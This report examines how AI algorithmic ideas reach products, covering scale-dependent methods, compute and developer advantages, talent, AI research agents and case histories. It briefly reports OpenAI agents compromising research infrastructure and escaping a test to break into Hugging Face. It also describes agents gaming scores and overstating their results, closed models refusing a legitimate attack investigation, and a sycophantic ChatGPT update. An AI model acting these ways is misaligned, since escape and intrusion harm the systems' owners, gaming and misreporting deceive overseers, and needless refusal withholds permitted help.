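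Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, uses figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper to separate the effect of new ideas from that of bigger runs. The total efficiency gain reached about 21,400 by 2025 with compute growing as it did historically. The same ideas would have given a gain of about 155 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. By this calculation, a developer that adopted every published idea but never got more chips would have received less than 1% of the efficiency gain that developers of the largest models received. The 21,400 figure relies on the long extrapolation, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

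### Ideas that help only at scale, and ideas that stop helping

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, distinguish compute-independent advances, which give similar gains at low and high compute, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm at low compute but give large gains at high compute. Their compute-dependent group includes the Transformer and sparse attention (in which a model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones). Their compute-independent group includes rotary position encoding, layer normalisation (the rescaling step in the table above) and FlashAttention.

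To test the scheme, the group trained small versions of GPT-2. Three compute-independent changes together gave a gain of about 3.5. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones. These results fit the theory, but the models were too small to show a compute-dependent change outperforming the baseline. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a later account by a member of the group, gives the size of the test models as about 165 million parameters.

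Some of these ideas become more useful at scale in ways that a loss curve doesn't show. Multi-query attention reduces how much a model must keep in memory about earlier tokens. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models, which had memory to spare. It became valuable once models grew large enough for memory to limit them. Josephson lists its training gain as 1, meaning no gain, because its benefit is saving memory.

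The mixture-of-experts design, which runs only a few of a model's sub-networks on each token, is harder to classify. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of about 2×. Sanderson and colleagues call it compute-dependent and estimate a gain of about 7×, partly because a developer needs a lot of memory and fast connections between chips to hold all the sub-networks. Forethought cites two studies that found the gain grows with compute, but they disagree widely about its size. One estimated 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP. If either study is right, scale-dependent ideas account for more than the 88% in the MIT calculation.

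Better data may be worth less as computing grows. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer methods a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain that would result if the two separate gains multiplied. The newer collections are strictly filtered, which Patel and Han think helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to spare for poor text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to reread the same pages many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, reports that with enough compute it is best not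 to filter at all.

Patel and Han also argue that their test undervalues new methods. Many changes to a model's design, such as Moonshot's limit on attention scores, stop long training runs from failing or let a model fit across thousands of chips. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP rarely has those problems, so a fix for them appears to bring no gain. Such a fix can decide whether a lab's expensive run succeeds, even though it is worth almost nothing to a small group.

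There is less evidence on post-training. A model can benefit from reinforcement learning only if it already solves some of the problems. Small models may fail too often to benefit, and Forethought mentions several papers in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to be worth more at scale but knows of no study that has measured how the gain changes with compute.

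Labs that can afford larger tests are also more likely to discover ideas whose gains grow with compute, because such ideas may look unimpressive in small tests. Josephson discusses an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many of these effects. On this view, a lab can find such an idea without a full-scale run, but it still needs medium-sized runs, which universities can seldom afford.

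### What separates the models that companies release

Controlled experiments compare methods under the same conditions. Another approach is to look at released models and ask how much of the difference between them comes from compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Thompson also worked on the MIT experiments. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for guessing, and fitted the equation

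ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the model's score as a fraction. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. β₀ is a constant, C is training compute, and β is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. The estimate of β is 0.79, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. δ depends only on the release period and represents progress that all developers share. ν depends on the developer and represents its lasting advantage in methods and data, the "secret sauce" of the title. ε is the remainder, which is specific to the model.

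Dividing δ or ν by β converts it into a factor of compute. The value of δ for the last period, mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.69, which gives

10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5.

A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed 7.5 times as much compute for the same score. Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much from their compute as the baseline group of small developers, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was about 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

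Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to it. That share depends on the compute level used as the baseline, so the change from one leading model to a later one is easier to interpret. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 points in log-odds. Compute added 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

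Llama 2 was not the frontier model of its period, since OpenAI had released GPT-4, which was larger and better, in March 2023. Starting from GPT-4 would shrink the rise in both compute and score. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is also doubtful. OpenAI has not published it, and the dataset's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the chips and time used for GPT-4.5's final run comes to only about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. With that figure and the same β, compute would contribute about 2.3 points instead of 2.9, which would still be most of the improvement.

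Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates for closed models. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, and compute again appeared to contribute most, at 1.5 points of the 1.8-point rise. But their compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, seems to count all 671 billion of its parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token. Counting only the active ones gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times as much as Llama 2. Compute would then contribute about 0.5 points, and better methods and data would account for most of the rise. A full correction would require fitting the equation again, since other mixture-of-experts models may have the same problem. Until then, the repeat analysis only weakly supports the claim that compute dominates.

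The estimates for individual developers are uncertain too. OpenAI's estimated advantage is a factor of about 10, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no advantage. The margins for Anthropic and xAI also include no advantage. These three companies' private methods matter most for the comparison with universities, but the dataset contains few of their models. Many of its entries are variants of the same open-weight models, with 770 entries derived from 211 base models.

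The factor of 61 may also partly reflect what developers trained their models to do. A company that selects or generates text resembling exam questions can raise a small model's MMLU-Pro score more than its other abilities. Microsoft's Phi models, which rely heavily on text written by other models, are a well-known example of small models with high scores. Ho points out that the calculation also leaves out the compute of any larger model that produced the training text, which makes the smaller model look more efficient. When Mertens and colleagues switched to a test of difficult mathematics, the spread within developers rose from 41 to 186. They suggest that some companies had specifically targeted mathematics. A general advantage in method should vary less between tests.

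The equation is a poor test of whether ideas gain value with scale, because in it shared progress multiplies every model's compute by the same amount. Mertens and colleagues also tried a version in which β could change over time. Their estimate of β rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as it would if newer methods made the curve steeper, but the rise was well within the margin of error. The dataset also begins five years after the Transformer appeared, so it doesn't cover the largest change in slope that the MIT experiments found.

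Below the frontier, better methods and data clearly mattered. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% had taken about 10^23.1 FLOP to train. A later Nvidia model reached the same score with 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less. Shared progress and the developers' own advantages contributed about equally to the reduction. A developer with modest resources can therefore match older performance with much less compute, while the leading labs apply many of the same improvements to much larger training runs.

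The data exclude reasoning models, which Epoch AI judged in August 2025 to be as large an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. The data also end in March 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 later that year. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI had trained a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. Even within one company, then, the best new model is not always the one with the most training compute.

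Magic, a small company without the 100,000 chips of a leading lab, has since made a large gain in pretraining as well. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4 Pro but was trained with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, for around $0.5 million. Magic then used the same recipe with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and the resulting model predicted text better than every publicly available open base model.

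## What do labs have besides computing power?

Magic's cheap recipe produced a strong base model, but the public gets little use from a base model until somebody turns it into a product and finds users for it. The economist David Teece studied this problem in older industries. His *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) examines why companies that invent something often earn less from it than their imitators do. Much of his answer rests on complementary assets, the other things a business needs to bring an invention to customers, such as factories, sales channels and repair services. If competitors can easily copy the invention, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the assets that are hard to get.

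One of Teece's examples is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and competitors such as General Electric were better able to provide them. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the scanner business within eight.

Some complementary assets are generic, so a newcomer can buy or rent them. Others are specialised, and Teece calls an asset cospecialised if it and the invention each depend on the other. Rented chips are close to generic. A coding tool designed around one company's model is cospecialised with it if the company also trains the model to work in the tool. Muon's inventors gave their code away, and most of the benefit went to companies that could afford pretraining, as Teece's theory would predict. The theory is about profit rather than speed, but a developer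 that lacks these assets has to build or rent them before its idea can reach many people, and that takes time.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) why a company has to do its own research even when other people's results are free. Absorptive capacity is a company's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, understand it and put it to commercial use. It depends on what the staff already know, and much of it comes from the company's own research. It builds up over time, so a company that stops investing in a field may later fail to see which new results matter. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a company could gain this ability just by hiring, because part of the knowledge concerns its own systems and routines.

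Moonshot's work on Muon is an example of absorptive capacity. The code was public, but Moonshot's engineers still had to work out why Muon faltered in larger models and adapt it. A team that already trains large models is likely to do this faster than a team that never has.

### Where the researchers work

Companies have hired many of the people who best understand new techniques. In 2013 University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a startup that had grown out of his laboratory, and joined the company with two graduate students. To measure the wider movement from universities to companies, a group of economists linked academic publication records to US Census Bureau data on employers and employees, and followed the jobs, pay and output of 42,000 AI researchers over two decades.

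The share of the researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Researchers began leaving universities more often around 2017. Most of the increase came from young researchers, many of whom went to companies with at least 1,000 employees that were at least 20 years old, a group that excludes OpenAI, founded in 2015.

Pay is one likely reason researchers move to industry. Earnings of the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Top industry earners went from making about twice as much as top academics to about five times as much. Researchers who left academia for good earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved from one academic job to another.

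After a permanent move to industry, researchers wrote on average 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few academics patent anything. The chance of patenting in a given year rose by only six percentage points, while the chance of publishing a paper fell by 30. Other researchers therefore learn less from a colleague who has moved, while the new employer gains the person's published ideas and the experience that never went into a paper.

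These are averages, and they don't prove that industry jobs caused the whole change. Some researchers may have moved because they already wanted to build products and were tired of writing papers. The boundary between universities and industry is also less sharp than the job counts suggest, since a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs. More importantly, the data cover only the United States and end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They show how the labs built up their research staff, but not how many people have moved since or what those people now earn.

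### Engineering, training environments and feedback

Researchers need a lot of help to get an idea into a large model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), they design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build software to try it at scale, watch the training for faults and unsafe behaviour, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others. Several teams at OpenAI have held regular office hours to help researchers repair their experiments, and the company has an internal channel for the same purpose. In a university laboratory, a doctoral student may have to do most of these jobs alone.

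Even a lab with plenty of chips and staff can get stuck. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's base models predict a fixed collection of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports the result as log-perplexity, another name for the loss described earlier. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. At each position in the text, one looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With N tokens in all,

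log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p.

A lower score means better prediction. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, yet Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that their scores differ little. Over that period, OpenAI released one larger model, GPT-4.5, but otherwise improved its models mainly through post-training and reasoning.

According to a LessWrong commenter (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*), it was widely known that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. A new base model then arrived in about March 2026, and OpenAI's president described it as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this account is right, one of the richest labs in the world went a long time without using some of its good ideas because its engineers had not yet made a larger run work. The evidence is circumstantial, but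 it is a reason not to assume that a lab uses an idea as soon as it has the chips.

Reinforcement learning requires another asset, a supply of training environments. An environment gives the model a task, such as repairing a faulty program, with tools for doing it and a way to grade the result. Somebody has to write the tasks and make sure the model can't earn a high grade by cheating. Startups now specialize in this work, and Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a January 2026 guide to it. A university could in principle buy from the same suppliers, so part of this asset is generic. The system that runs thousands of environments at once during training is harder to buy, and Moonshot built its own for Kimi K2.

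An accident in July 2026 showed how much a lab depends on that system. OpenAI found that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that provides isolated compartments for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work, though OpenAI had also chosen to pause this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Researchers still had the chips but for a time couldn't use them as before. In August, new security rules restricted work on one class of models, and within a week other models were using about 85% of the computing this freed.

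Developers can use feedback from users to decide what to train for. In the best-known demonstration, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected requests that customers had sent to the company's models, paid people to write and rank answers, and trained new models on those answers and rankings. The raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show how useful customers' own ratings would be, because paid workers judged the answers.

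User ratings can also mislead labs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and later partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

Feedback also shapes the software around a model, which developers call a harness. It gives the model its tools, files and instructions, and controls what happens after each step. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis compared leading models on tests of long tasks such as programming and web research. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 but was not better to use, and attributes this to Anthropic's long work on its harness. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on the same tests than Anthropic's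 Fable 5, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They say this is partly because of Anthropic's products and partly because public tests are an imperfect guide, since a developer can build training environments that closely resemble them. The preference of one firm's staff is weak evidence, but it agrees with Moonshot's admission that K3 is less pleasant to use than its American rivals.

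### How products spread an idea and pay for the next one

When people use ChatGPT or Claude, their app sends each request to the company's servers, where software passes it to a model. To release an improved version, the company loads the new weights onto its servers and directs requests to them. It usually starts with a small share of requests to check for faults, then increases the share. Users don't have to install anything, and most don't need to know that the model has changed. OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT to a huge number of people this way in April 2025, and withdrew it the same way.

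OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that its Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. A technique that makes either company's next model better at arithmetic can therefore help more than a billion people soon after the model is ready. Releases have also become more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 213 days before reasoning models.

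Some delays remain. Business customers can keep their software on one version of a model so that an update doesn't break it, and they switch only after running their own tests. A company may hold back a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for 218 days, or release it first to selected customers. A company with a very large audience may also be slow to use a new idea, as Google was with its own Transformer.

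An open-weight model has to go through more steps to reach users. After the developer publishes the weights, a hosting company has to download them, adapt its serving software to any new design, and find enough chips. Customers then have to decide to switch. If a technique exists only as a paper, somebody must first train a model with it.

Labs also have revenue from users. Subscriptions and API fees help pay for the chips, staff and data needed to build the next model, and a better model attracts more customers. Investors and lenders provide more money because they expect the revenue to grow. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since it released its coding tool, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a year, so it is more than the company has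 actually received.

In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more than its estimated compute bill for all of 2025, which was $6.8 billion. In 2023 the bill was $433 million. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Several of them are the main developers of open-weight models, and their lower revenue limits what they can spend on their next training runs. Universities have no comparable income, and their grants don't increase just because more people use their techniques.

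A developer no longer needs its own servers to reach many users, because companies like Fireworks host open-weight models for others. In Teece's terms, hosting has become more generic. Fireworks now processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues note is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026.

The comparison exaggerates how far the market has moved. It sets Fireworks' traffic in August against OpenAI's in March, and it leaves out ChatGPT. Tokens from open-weight models are also usually much cheaper, so equal volume doesn't mean equal revenue.

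World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites contrary evidence based on a different measure. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' API use of language models in finished products. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and its 2025 estimate predates the strongest open-weight models of 2026. The article's author works for Reflection, which supports open weights and has an interest in showing that the market is too concentrated. Neither figure establishes how much of today's use goes to open-weight models.

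Open-weight models can also help people whose requests the labs' closed models refuse. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, the leading closed models refused to help because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as hacking. According to the World Economic Forum article, the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, instead.

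Outside hosts help a lab distribute an open-weight model more than they help it earn money. A customer who uses Kimi K3 through a host pays the host, and Moonshot gets a share only if the licence requires one. This helps explain why K3's licence has special terms for larger companies that sell access to it. Without such payments, even a popular open-weight model may earn its lab little money to develop the next one.

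### AI agents as research workers

The labs now use their own models to do part of their research. Before June 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than humans worked. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. An agent's day isn't equal to a person's, because some of the work fails or has to be repeated.

OpenAI's follow-up report in November, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often the agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

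| Task | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Watching training runs for problems | no earlier figure | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | no earlier figure | 25% (August–October) |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise in the success rate doesn't by itself show that the agents improved. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, the rate would go up even with the same model. Researchers who trust their agents may instead give them harder work, which would lower the rate.

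When asked hypothetically, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. This measures how valuable researchers believe the agents are. There is also some evidence from finished work. Epoch AI estimates that on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged code that would normally take very great effort. A year later, the share was about 8%.

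None of this shows how much faster the models themselves improve. The pretraining record that Pachocki published comes closer, because it measures a result of the research. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Because log-perplexity is an average of logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means that the model typically gives the correct token

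e^0.156 ≈ 1.17

times as much probability as before, a gain of 17%. The earlier rate corresponds to about 2% a year.

Under the scaling formula in the previous section, loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows steadily. Something else must therefore explain the acceleration, such as faster growth in compute, better data or better methods. AI agents may have contributed to the methods, but it isn't possible to separate their work from the rest using the record. gw thinks it makes sense to start with a simpler explanation, that two years of ordinary human research reached the models at once and OpenAI finally used chips it already had. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training FLOP, which would at least separate the effect of larger runs.

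The measurements have weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that the collection of test code is small, and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. A model that reads longer tokens has more to predict at each step, so its score can look worse even if it predicts the code as a whole equally well. Without a correction, the change could hide some progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look sharper. Anthropic's chief science officer points out that the record also leaves out reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

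Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then removed most of what they had found most informative from the published version, saying the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), one of them is that Anthropic's research has sped up over the past year and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase.

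Tadepalli disputes the 80%. When agents make researchers more productive, a company has more ideas to test and good reason to buy more chips for testing them. One model of this relationship is

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If agents double the amount of research labour while compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the speed, the company must double its R&D compute too. Counting the added compute separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. The exponents are assumptions, but if the formula's general form is right, an agent is worth more to a lab with a million chips than to a group with eight.

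*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents can do an entire research project. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published that method after the models' training data ended.

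Neither agent came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the extra time and excluding gains from changes the rules didn't allow. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, although their working notes indicated that this was misleading. Their reports overstated how new and useful the methods were, so a human had to check everything.

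Newer models also failed to match the human method, though they had probably read about it during training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several poor results. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one. However, the test covers only one technique, and according to the paper, recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

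These results are compatible with OpenAI's. Epoch AI asked its agents to choose an idea, test it and judge the result alone, while OpenAI counted separate tasks that humans had chosen and could step in on. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's September report needed at least one intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. So far, then, agents help most with the many small jobs between an idea and a finished model, where the labs already have the most staff and equipment. The help is uneven even there, since work on the code that serves models to users had the lowest success rate of the tasks reported.

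Universities and open-source developers can buy access to most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents on the day of release, though the labs can use new models internally before then. Cost is a larger obstacle. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Ten academics who matched the median researcher would pay about $6 million a year, assuming 250 working days.

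## How did particular ideas get from paper to product?

Papers and release notes include enough dates to measure how quickly six well-known ideas came into use. The table lists the month when outsiders could first read about each idea, the first large model publicly known to use it, and the first release that brought it to many people. "Large" means large for its kind and time. Each delay is the number of calendar months from the first publication.

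| Idea | Where it came from | First publication | First large model | First wide deployment | Months to large model | Months to wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | June 2017 | OpenAI's GPT, June 2018 | Google Search, October 2019 | 12 | 28 |
| Latent diffusion | German universities and the startup Runway | December 2021 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 8 | 8 |
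| Direct preference optimization | Stanford | May 2023 | Tülu 2, November 2023 | Meta's assistant, April 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| Muon | Jordan and colleagues | October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 | 9 |
| Reasoning trained on its own correct answers | Stanford and Google | March 2022 | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | ChatGPT, September 2024 | 30 | 30 |
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind | November 2020 (results only) | AlphaFold 2 itself | Public database, July 2021 | 0 | 8 |

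### The Transformer

With an LSTM, a chip had to finish processing one token before it could start the next. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced this with a calculation that handles all the tokens together:

softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d)·V

Each token has one row in each of the matrices Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ gives a relevance score for every pair of tokens, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a row of K, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much of each row of V goes into the result. After three and a half days of training, the team's larger translation model beat the best earlier English–German systems by more than two points on the standard scale.

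The first GPT appeared a year after the Transformer, and OpenAI needed to change very little of the original design to build it. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used only the half of the Transformer that generates text, a variant that Google researchers had already tried. They trained a 12-layer model to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it for each task. The model set new records on 9 of 12 tests.

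Google Search was the first product to bring the Transformer to a huge audience, although people often say that Google failed to use its own invention. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a Transformer that uses the words on both sides of a word to interpret it. Google began using BERT to rank search results on 25 October 2019 (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*). Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* estimates that BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Some BERT models pushed the limits of ordinary hardware, so Google used its own AI chips to serve search results for the first time.

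Google seems to have taken more than two years to bring the Transformer to Search. BERT came 16 months after the Transformer, and Search began using it 12 months later. However, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that the company had used Transformers in Search immediately.

Google took far longer to release a chatbot. Engineer Daniel De Freitas started one called Meena as a side project around 2018, and Google described it in a 2020 paper. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Fox Business, recounts that Meena's developers asked to release it, if only in a limited form. Google's leadership refused, saying it fell short of company principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, joined the project, which became LaMDA. He and De Freitas also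 tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. In late 2021 they left to found the chatbot company Character.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*). OpenAI hadn't rushed either, since it fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model that had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. It opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March (Hsiao and Collins, 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback*), 111 days after ChatGPT's release and nearly six years after the Transformer paper.

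Google's leaders give different reasons for the delay. Co-founder Brin (2025) says in the talk *Google Origins and AI Futures* that Google did not take the Transformer seriously enough, invested too little in scaling it up, and was "too scared" to release chatbots because they say foolish things. Pichai puts more weight on quality. He says the version of LaMDA he saw was too toxic to release, and Google did not yet have a complete version trained with human feedback. He adds that OpenAI may have seen a clearer sign of progress because programmers were already using its models. Current and former employees told the *Journal* that executives also feared for the company's reputation and search advertising.

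Google already had the researchers, the data centres, a working prototype and an enormous audience. Its quick response to ChatGPT suggests that the main obstacle had been deciding to release a chatbot, although some technical work remained and the preview of Bard contained factual errors. Google also lost some of its best people because of the delay. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character's technology and brought Shazeer back. In June 2026 Shazeer announced a move to OpenAI.

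### Latent diffusion

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to its training images. It can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Latent diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, and a separate network turns the result back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell. That reduces the number of values the model must handle at each step from 786,432 to 16,384, a factor of 48.

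Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and colleagues published the method in December 2021. Most of them worked in a university group that had moved from Heidelberg to Munich, and one was at Runway, a startup that makes video tools. They released their code and trained a fairly large text-to-image model themselves. They needed more chips to go further, and Stability AI, a young British company, paid for them. The German nonprofit LAION had already collected billions of captioned images from the web.

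Training the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s and cost roughly $600,000. The 256 chips that Stability AI provided could do this in 24 days of continuous work. A university group with four A100s would have needed more than four years.

Stability AI released the weights in August 2022, eight months after the paper. Compression made the model small enough to run on a good gaming computer, so users did not have to wait for a company to give them access. OpenAI had shown a comparable system, DALL·E 2, in April, but kept a waiting list until late September. In this case, the open developers reached the general public first, using a company's chips to develop an idea from a university. Rombach and several colleagues later founded their own company, Black Forest Labs.

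### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. OpenAI's earlier method first trained a separate reward model to predict people's rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers with higher rewards. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed in May 2023 that developers could skip both steps by using DPO.

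Their argument starts from the goal of the older method, which is to earn a high reward r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x without moving too far from the original model, π₀. A number β sets how strongly the method penalises movement. The best possible model under this goal is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

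r(x, y) = β·ln(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)) + β·ln Z(x).

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the training loss is therefore

−ln σ(β·ln(π(y₁|x) ÷ π₀(y₁|x)) − β·ln(π(y₂|x) ÷ π₀(y₂|x))),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Each term needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the answers. The developer doesn't need a reward model and doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

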